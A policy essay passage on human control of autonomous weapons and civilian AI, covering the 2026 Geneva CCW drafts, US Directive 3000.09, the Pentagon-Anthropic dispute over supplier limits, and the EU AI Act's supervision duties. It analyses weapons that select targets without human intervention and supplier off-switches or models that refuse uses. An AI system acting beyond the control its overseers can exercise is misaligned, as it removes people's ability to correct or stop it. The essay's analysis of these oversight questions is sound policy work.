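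The December draft set a firmer limit on target types. It would have restricted the use of autonomous weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC understood as military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other things become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Such a bus may stop being a lawful target ten minutes into the forty, while a tank would still be one at the end. The July 2026 draft left the restriction out, and the ICRC asked the group to put it back. Without it, the commander could add buses to the drones' target list and would have to judge under the general law of war whether that was acceptable.

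The next measure prevents the system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without a human, including through machine learning during the flight. The drones could not add a fourth vehicle type or extend their search beyond the box. They could probably still choose their own route and dodge enemy fire. Türkiye stated for the record that it reads the measure as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised. This seems sensible, although "self-protection" could become a large exception if it included shooting back.

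The drones should also be capable of timely deactivation "and/or" have a way to destroy or disable themselves. Because of the "and/or", these drones meet the measure by destroying themselves after forty minutes, even though nobody can switch them off. If villagers flee across the box in the fifteenth minute, nobody can call off the attack. The commander should have considered that possibility before launch, but the measure does not require a link through which anyone could act on new information. To require one, a drafter would have to replace "and/or" with "and", and accept that the army could not use the weapon where the enemy jams its signals.

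The remaining preparatory measures are that states should review the weapon's legality and test it, including with realistic simulations. They should also train operators and commanders in what it can and cannot do, and take steps against automation bias, though the draft doesn't describe any. Since nobody can supervise these drones in flight, the bias would cause harm if a planner trusted the advertised accuracy or the software's estimate of civilian presence too readily before launch.

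### What changed before adoption

On the final day of the session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the two countries' opposition had put agreement in doubt. The group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September, though the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch accused some states, including Russia and the United States, of insisting on changes that weakened widely supported provisions.

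The Chair had already removed the "shall" paragraph on making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring unlawful weapons. According to a United Nations transcript from 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The final version also cut references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch. Losing those references is serious because a commander can only use the controls that engineers have built. The commander in the example cannot set a forty-minute timer if the manufacturer did not fit one.

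The group also deleted the reference to ethical considerations and narrowed the legal scope. In the December text, the purpose of human judgement and control was compliance with international law, "in particular" the law of war. Human Rights Watch describes the final scope as the law of war alone, but the Chair's summary refers to international law applicable in armed conflict, which could be somewhat broader. Panama had argued during the session that human rights law and customary law also apply in wartime.

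The December draft had no requirements for predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, as Acheson noted in January in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). The July draft included them, but the adopted final report did not. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation had pointed out that these terms have separate technical meanings and suggested requiring only that a system be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That would have been a reasonable compromise. The final report does retain a more general requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

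At least one change made the text stronger. The December draft used "should" for legal reviews, but hours before adoption Türkiye listed the paragraph on them among those that used "must". The report also kept the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. It affirmed that compliance requires human control and judgement, which was a real concession by governments that had objected to the term "human control".

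### Whether existing law is enough

Russia holds that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said there was no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Russia accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to choose its form and method. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. That is possible if they are more accurate, but the delegate offered no evidence. The claim also does not justify leaving the most unpredictable weapons unregulated.

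The United States has made a more technical case. On 3 September its delegate wanted the text to state existing law accurately and clearly mark anything that went beyond it, because states belong to different treaties. Both governments opposed a legally binding agreement in November, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

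Türkiye joined the consensus on the report but stated its own interpretation of it. It interprets each "must" as referring to obligations a state already has. A state that has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on targeting, would therefore not take on that treaty's obligations through the report. Türkiye also said that "control and human judgement" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

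Türkiye and the ICRC hold similar positions on constant control but disagree about whether new law is needed. The ICRC (2026) proposes a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons through limits on targets, duration, scale and area. The ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers as a case where states acted before a weapon had caused widespread suffering.

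The ban on targeting people is the most demanding of these proposals, and it is missing from the group's text. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not risk serious violations. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and software would have to recognise this from a gesture or a posture. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons. Its proposed wording would forbid any system that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. Under this rule, the loitering munition could still target tanks, even with crews inside, but armies could not load it with a profile of a human body. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, also calls this ban critical for protecting civilians,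 but concedes that states are unlikely to agree on it soon.

In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, the Stop Killer Robots coalition asked for the preparatory measures, which include testing, training and steps against bias, to become legal requirements. Austria gave a different reason for wanting a treaty, saying that without one, states would develop many national interpretations.

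This last argument is the best answer to the claim that existing law suffices. Everyone agrees that an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians, but one army may conclude that this rule allows a search of forty minutes while another allows twelve hours, and neither has to explain its choice. A treaty would help only if it settled such questions, and the group's text mostly leaves them to the user. Making the current wording binding would require states to set limits without specifying how strict those limits must be.

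### The November 2026 Review Conference

Support for negotiations had grown steadily before the Review Conference. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members in favour in August, and by early September there were 70, a majority. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee votes by majority and its resolutions do not bind states, so a government could support this one without giving up any weapon.

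In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Their proposal failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Early on 21 November, the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument.

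The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Members used "elaborate" instead, as they had in 2021, when they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). This time the group is to elaborate an instrument, which is a step forward, but its legal nature is undecided. The group is expected to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, and any one member will be able to block that recommendation too.

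The mandate also describes the instrument as dealing with applying and implementing the law of war. Governments that want no new obligations will probably cite this against the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, which goes beyond what the law of war expressly forbids. Supporters of the ban can reply that the mandate also covers "other possible measures".

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC said it regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down and said more than 95 countries had spoken in favour of a treaty during the conference.

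The coalition had suggested that supporters could start negotiations in the General Assembly if states could not agree in the CCW. No single state could veto a treaty there, so it could include firmer limits and perhaps the ban on targeting people. But the United States and Russia would be free not to join.

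## Turning the standard into national military orders

The Geneva group has until 2028 to produce an instrument, which may not be legally binding, so for now the detailed rules on autonomous weapons come from national governments. In the United States the main one is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It binds the armed forces and the Pentagon's own offices. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or police and border agencies. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles.

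### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's core rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it.

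Under the American rules, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The Chair in Geneva made much the same distinction in September 2026. The ten loitering munitions that search a set area for three types of armoured vehicle would therefore be autonomous under the American rules, but they would be semi-autonomous if sent against one chosen convoy.

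The label matters because an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

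In the first review, the officials check the design, the testing plans, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal opinion. In the second, they check that tests and training have shown that operators can exercise judgment with the weapon, that lawyers have finished their review, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

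One quite concrete requirement is that the weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. The manufacturer of the loitering munition would have to build in something like the forty-minute timer, which the December 2025 Geneva draft only recommended. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intended a twelve-hour search over 600 square kilometres would also comply.

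Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming it

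The second exemption covers a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. "Supervised" means that an operator can end the engagement before it does unacceptable damage. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets fits none of the exemptions, so it always needs the review. The directive does not ban such a weapon, though the ICRC's proposed treaty would.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The core design rule and the duty to obey the law of war still apply, but the reviewing officials no longer check the design before troops get the weapon. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

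Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the review is, or whether the panel ever turns down a request. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon and did not cover laboratory work or field experiments, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined later that year to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

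### Why the phrase does not put a person in the loop

The American directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials sometimes describe the policy that way. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator after activation, and it sets out how to get such a weapon approved. That procedure would be pointless if a person had to authorise every strike.

The commander can instead exercise this judgment earlier, when deciding where to send the drones, for how long and against which vehicles. This resembles the ICRC's view that people must control an attack's effects but need not control the weapon constantly. But the ICRC wants binding limits on those earlier choices, while the directive leaves them to the commander's intentions.

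The standard depends heavily on the word "appropriate", which the directive does not define. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. Like "context-appropriate" in Geneva, the term lets the required level of human judgment vary with the weapon, but somebody has to set that level. Under the directive, the same department sets the level, applies it, can waive the review and does not disclose the results.

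The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has gathered some evidence on how well the Pentagon follows its softer standards. It surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the others.

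Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The 2021 principles are only a memo, but the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon enters service. A weapon whose team has no monitoring plan should therefore fail the second review.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. It did not publish the new version, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy for a story that NDTV carried in June. A new chapter on the future says that a human initiates actions in current systems, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

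This would move people from in the loop, where the system waits for their approval, to on the loop, where they only monitor it, and in some cases out of the loop. If an officer on the loop is busy with another screen, the strike goes ahead instead of waiting for approval.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts can be true, because the chapter describes the future and the reply describes the present. But whether the reply is accurate depends on which decisions the Pentagon regards as critical and which software it counts as AI. The directive exempts defensive weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without a person approving each shot.

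The doctrine also warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Doctrine guides officers more than it binds them, and the directive already permits the systems in the new chapter if senior officials approve them. The chapter therefore probably matters more as a sign of what commanders will ask for than as a change in what they are allowed to use.

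### Memorandum 11 and the missing update

President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and must review the directive every year after that.

The memorandum gives little guidance on what the new version should contain. The new version must ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command and fit a general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which describes a person on or over the loop. The memorandum does not mention the phrase about appropriate human judgment.

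Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later about the risks of a hasty update. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Other Democrats in Congress worried that the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

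The deadline passed, and by late September the government had still not released a new directive, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cited a Washington Post story. The 2023 text remained the only public version. The Pentagon may have finished an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. It is therefore unclear what a new version would require, and the available hints conflict.

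IANS also reported that the United States and Russia had forced negotiators in Geneva to drop a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. A government can follow a rule at home and still not want other states to hold it to that rule, so this doesn't necessarily mean a looser directive is coming. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* reports that in November Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a conference that "appropriate human judgment at every level" was necessary. His office is one of those that approve autonomous weapons, so the old wording seems to have survived at least in how officials talk.

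Hegseth has meanwhile pushed for speed. In a memo of 28 September on counter-drone weapons, he tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.

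The memo leaves the rules on using these weapons unchanged, and delay can kill soldiers when enemy drones are overhead. But the memo makes refusing a request more work than granting one, which is a poor incentive for a safety reviewer. Some of these weapons could also qualify for the directive's exemptions for defensive systems, and then the senior officials would not review them either.

Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

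### What the Senate committee would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, which also contains the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements meant to make it more specific. As the Arms Control Association describes them, these requirements go further than the directive in several places.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft (June 2026) |
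|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Design must allow it | Pentagon must ensure that personnel exercise it |
| Supervision | No general requirement; a condition of two exemptions | Systems must allow human operators to supervise |
| Intervention | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Systems must include a way to intervene or terminate |
| Manual fallback | No specific requirement | Fail-safe mechanisms must enable manual control |
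| Monitoring data | Interface must give feedback on the system's status | Controllers must get adequate monitoring data |
| Targeting records | Technologies and data sources must be auditable | Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Testing | Realistic tests, with further testing after changes | Statutory test criteria, with the operational test office responsible |
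| Incidents | Data collection and monitoring after fielding | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The change in the first row matters because a weapon can have every control a commander might need and still go to a unit that never uses them. The directive deals with this partly through training and a general duty of care. The draft would make the Pentagon responsible for whether people actually exercise judgment, though the Pentagon would still have to decide how much judgment is appropriate.

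The draft leaves unclear whether the requirement applies to the weapon as built or to each attack, and a drafter should specify which. Engineers could give each loitering munition a radio link and an abort command, so that the system allows for supervision and intervention, but nobody can supervise the drone once the enemy jams the link. The army may still launch it under the first reading, but under the second must keep these drones out of jammed areas, where it may want them most.

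Manual control makes more sense for a ship's gun than for a small drone that nobody can reach. It also depends on crews who can still aim and fire without the software, and operators lose skills they rarely use, as Bainbridge argued about process plants.

The targeting records could be the most useful part of the draft. If a drone hits a tractor, investigators need to know whether the software misclassified it as a tank or the commander drew the search area badly. With simple software, engineers can record the rule that the weapon applied. A neural network has no comparable rule, but the drone can at least save the image, the classification and the confidence score. These records would be enough to catch many errors, even if they do not explain why the network made them.

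The incident repository would let the services learn from one another's mistakes. It should include near misses, such as when a supervisor stops a wrong strike in time, so that the Pentagon can learn from the errors supervisors catch as well as those they miss.

The draft is less reassuring about testing capacity. It relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that weapons work as expected against a real enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Having more weapons to test and fewer people to test them would make the statutory criteria hard to meet, however they are worded.

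None of this binds the Pentagon until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law. The bill was not final in October, and National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted that only the Senate version included the section on a robotics command. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about congressional support for the command.

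The human judgment rules may fare differently from the command, because the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text and they partly repeat what the Pentagon already does, including the senior review. Writing existing practice into statute would still have some value, because a defence secretary could not rewrite it as they can a directive.

### Whether a supplier may set limits

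A company that supplies AI to the military may also want a say in how much control people keep. The Pentagon ran Anthropic's models on its classified networks, including for operations in Iran. NDTV reports that Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over this in 2026 and labelled the company a national security threat. The Pentagon still uses models from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI on its networks.

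The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on autonomous weapons than their dispute suggests. If the Pentagon does keep a human in the loop for every critical decision, Anthropic's condition would have changed little in the short run. They disagreed about who gets to decide when that practice should change.

The government's best argument is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but neither has much power over a company's directors. A supplier with no knowledge of the battlefield might also interpret its own limits on use during a war and cut off a system that troops depend on. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet on Memorandum 11, blames the previous administration for dependence on single vendors that "left our warfighters exposed".

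The government also has a safety argument. A weapon is approved based on tests of a particular version. If the supplier quietly changed the model afterwards, even to make it more cautious, commanders could have a system that no longer behaves as it did in the tests.

However, the supplier often knows better than the buyer where its product fails, and manufacturers routinely state what their products are unfit for. The government can also refuse the terms and buy elsewhere. And because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person in the loop, a contract could be the only binding promise that a person will decide.

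That last point supports legislation more than it supports relying on companies. A supplier can abandon its limits when a competitor offers to work without any. According to the fact sheet, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies in May, so one company's refusal now prevents very little. Michael said it had not been hard to stop using Anthropic's models. If so, the limits were a weak safeguard, but the Pentagon also depended on Anthropic less than the argument against such limits implies.

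Memorandum 11 responds to the dispute by requiring that no company be able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must ensure this through contracts or other means. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

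The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text itself is somewhat narrower. It plainly covers a remote off-switch, and it might cover a model trained to refuse targeting requests, since a refusal prevents one use of the system. It does not cover a contract clause that rules out use in autonomous weapons, because such a clause gives the company a legal claim but no means of shutting the software down. Agencies could still adopt the broader reading, so a company that wants their business would be unwise to count on the narrower one.

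The rule against supplier off-switches seems right. A person at the supplier is outside the chain of command and may not know that stopping a weapon will leave a unit undefended. The case against limits agreed in advance is much weaker, because the government knows about them before it depends on the system.

Under the rule, a supplier that discovers its model mistakes ambulances for army trucks can warn the Pentagon, but cannot correct or withdraw the model without permission. Drafters who adopt this rule should therefore also require suppliers to report such faults, and give the government a deadline for acting on each report.

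### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's published policy sounds stricter than the American directive. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight", and the policy paper *Ambitious, safe, responsible* refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement".

"Control" suggests more than the American "judgment", since a person can judge an attack beforehand and have no power over it afterwards. But "context-appropriate" leaves the amount of involvement open, as "appropriate" does in the directive. Britain also told the Geneva group that human mechanisms are only one way armed forces control weapons. A British commander could therefore probably launch the loitering munitions into the jammed area too.

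NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The quoted phrase also appears in the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. The shared wording helps allies cooperate, but it does not ensure that they would allow the same strike. An American and a British officer planning a joint operation could both cite "appropriate" and disagree about whether forty minutes is too long.

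China issued a statement with the United States on nuclear weapons in 2024 and has argued in Geneva over the definition of an autonomous weapon. These are diplomatic positions, and they don't set how much judgment a Chinese officer must exercise before launching a weapon that selects its own targets.

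## Assigning supervision duties to makers and users of civilian AI

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An army's loitering munitions are therefore exempt even if a private contractor runs them. But if an army and a police force share a face-recognition system, the Act covers the police's use of it. If a defence ministry used AI to hire accountants, the exemption would apply only if that hiring counted as a defence purpose.

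For civilian systems, the Act divides supervision duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can supervise, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint those people. Neither article applies until 2 December 2027.

### Which systems are high-risk

Both articles cover only high-risk systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires an outside body to check. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration.

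Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant. A supermarket chain buys it to screen 3,000 applicants for 40 store-manager jobs. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for someone else's assessment. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and the software company's system scores applicants on their work history, which almost certainly counts as profiling. Having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't exempt the system either. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), under the Commission's draft guidelines human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

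A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot cannot easily avoid the rules for high-risk AI by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a written exclusion is not enough if the company's marketing promotes those uses.

The supermarket chain could also become a provider by accident. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an AI agent to sift CVs. If the chain did this with a general-purpose chatbot, it would owe the duties on both lists. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with documents and technical access. But if the maker had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, it would not have to help, and the chain could be responsible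 for the design of software it cannot inspect.

### What the provider must build in

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build controls into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The article then lists five things that the system must enable its supervisors to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not prescribe particular features, so the entries below for the two companies are examples of what might satisfy it.

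| What the supervisor must be able to do | What the software company could supply | What the supermarket chain would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Error rates for different groups of applicants; a warning about CV layouts that the tool misreads | Training, and somebody who checks for odd patterns in the scores |
| Remain aware of automation bias | An option to hide the score until the recruiter has read the CV | Recruiters who use that option |
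| Interpret the output correctly | The factors that raised or lowered a score | Recruiters who know that a score of 62 is not a 62% chance of success in the job |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button that moves a rejected applicant to the interview list | Permission to press it without asking a manager, and time to read the CV |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A switch that pauses the scoring and keeps all applications | Someone with authority to use it, and another way to process applications |

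The stop control must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". This is simple for a hiring tool, since a pause only delays hiring by a few days. It is much harder for a surgical robot, which may do more damage by stopping halfway through a cut than by finishing it.

The provider must also write instructions for use that describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the oversight measures. The system must be able to record events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct what it did.

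Article 14 does not require a recruiter to approve each rejection. Under that article, the tool could reject 2,800 applicants automatically while a recruiter watched, although EU data protection law limits decisions that a machine makes alone.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the chain to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The chain must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

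If the chain has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the authorities and the provider or distributor, and stop using the tool. The Act counts a breach of EU fundamental rights law as a serious incident, so if recruiters discovered that the tool was illegally marking women down, the chain would probably have to report it.

Suppose the software company supplies every control in the table, and the chain gives one recruiter two days to do all the reviewing. At three minutes per CV, the recruiter can read about 320 of the 3,000. Most recruiters would start with the highest scores, because the chain needs to fill its jobs. The override button would work, but it wouldn't help the applicants who needed it because nobody would open their applications.

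The software company has probably complied with Article 14. It is less clear that the chain has broken Article 26, since its recruiter is competent, trained and free to overrule the tool. Two days may fall short of "the necessary support", but the article doesn't mention time or set a minimum number of staff. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

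The instructions for use could close much of this gap, because the chain has to follow them. Suppose they required the deployer to read every shortlisted application and a random tenth of the rejected ones. With 200 people on the shortlist, that would be 480 CVs, or three full days of work. The chain would then have to find another day of a recruiter's time, and the recruiter would have some chance of noticing a systematic fault in the rejections.

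The provider has a commercial reason to ask the deployer for little oversight, because a tool that needs three days of checking is harder to sell than a rival's that needs one. A drafter who copies the EU's division of duties should therefore require the provider to state how much staff time its oversight measures need, and require the deployer to supply that time or justify a different amount.

Outsiders would also probably not learn of the chain's two-day arrangement unless an applicant complained or an authority investigated. A public body that used the tool would have to assess its impact on fundamental rights before first use, describe its oversight arrangements and notify the supervising authority of the results, but an ordinary private employer has no such duty.

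The 2026 amendment did not change these supervision duties, but it weakened a more general duty to train staff. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers of any AI system to do their best to ensure sufficient "AI literacy" among the people operating it. Now they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The stricter training requirement in Article 26 still applies, but only to people who supervise high-risk systems.

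### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must identify these people.

The word "separately" is important. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five, and they judge independently, both will wrongly confirm about one in 25. If the second checker sees the first one's answer, or both trust the software too much, the rate could stay close to one in five, and the second check would add little. Walter cites research by Fussey and Murray on British police, who assumed that a facial recognition system identified suspects correctly at three times its actual rate.

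The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police may sometimes have a good reason to skip the second check, because a suspect can walk away while an officer looks for a colleague. But the exception lets governments drop the check in settings where a false match can lead to arrest or detention. Police still can't make decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, but one officer's confirmation may be enough to satisfy that requirement.

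### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before then. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation attributes the delay to technical standards being late and national authorities being set up slowly.

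Under the amendment, Article 14 does not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market by the relevant start date only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to the regulation's preamble, this exemption applies to a type and model, not to each copy. If the software company lawfully sells its hiring tool to one customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to new customers in 2030 without meeting Article 14. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the supermarket chain would not have to meet the duties in Article 26 either.

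Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, gave hiring software as an example of this problem and warned that such a tool might stay outside the Act indefinitely, in an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is.

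Exempting older systems is defensible because companies built and bought them lawfully, and software changes so often that many will lose the exemption within a few years. How many lose it will depend on how strictly authorities interpret a "significant" change. But the exemption gives companies a reason to rush risky products to market before December 2027 and then leave them unchanged. A provider might hesitate to redesign its override controls if the change could make its product subject to the whole Act.

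Companies preparing for the new dates still lack much of the detail on how to comply. The Act presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, a technical document whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had finished only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies that standard as EN 18286, which covers quality management under Article 17. So providers cannot yet use a harmonised standard to show that people can effectively oversee their systems.

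The missing standards may determine how demanding Article 14 is, so it matters who writes them. In *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026), WITNESS, a human rights group that sits on some of the committees, expects the remaining standards by early 2027 and describes the rooms as overwhelmingly full of company representatives. Companies know the products and can pay people to attend, but they will also have to meet whatever test of oversight the committees choose. In November the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

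The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. The draft of May 2026 covers only whether a system is high-risk, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. Separate guidelines will cover the duties of providers and deployers. These will not bind the courts, but they could settle whether "necessary support" includes enough time to read the applications.

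### South Korea, Colorado and the federal government

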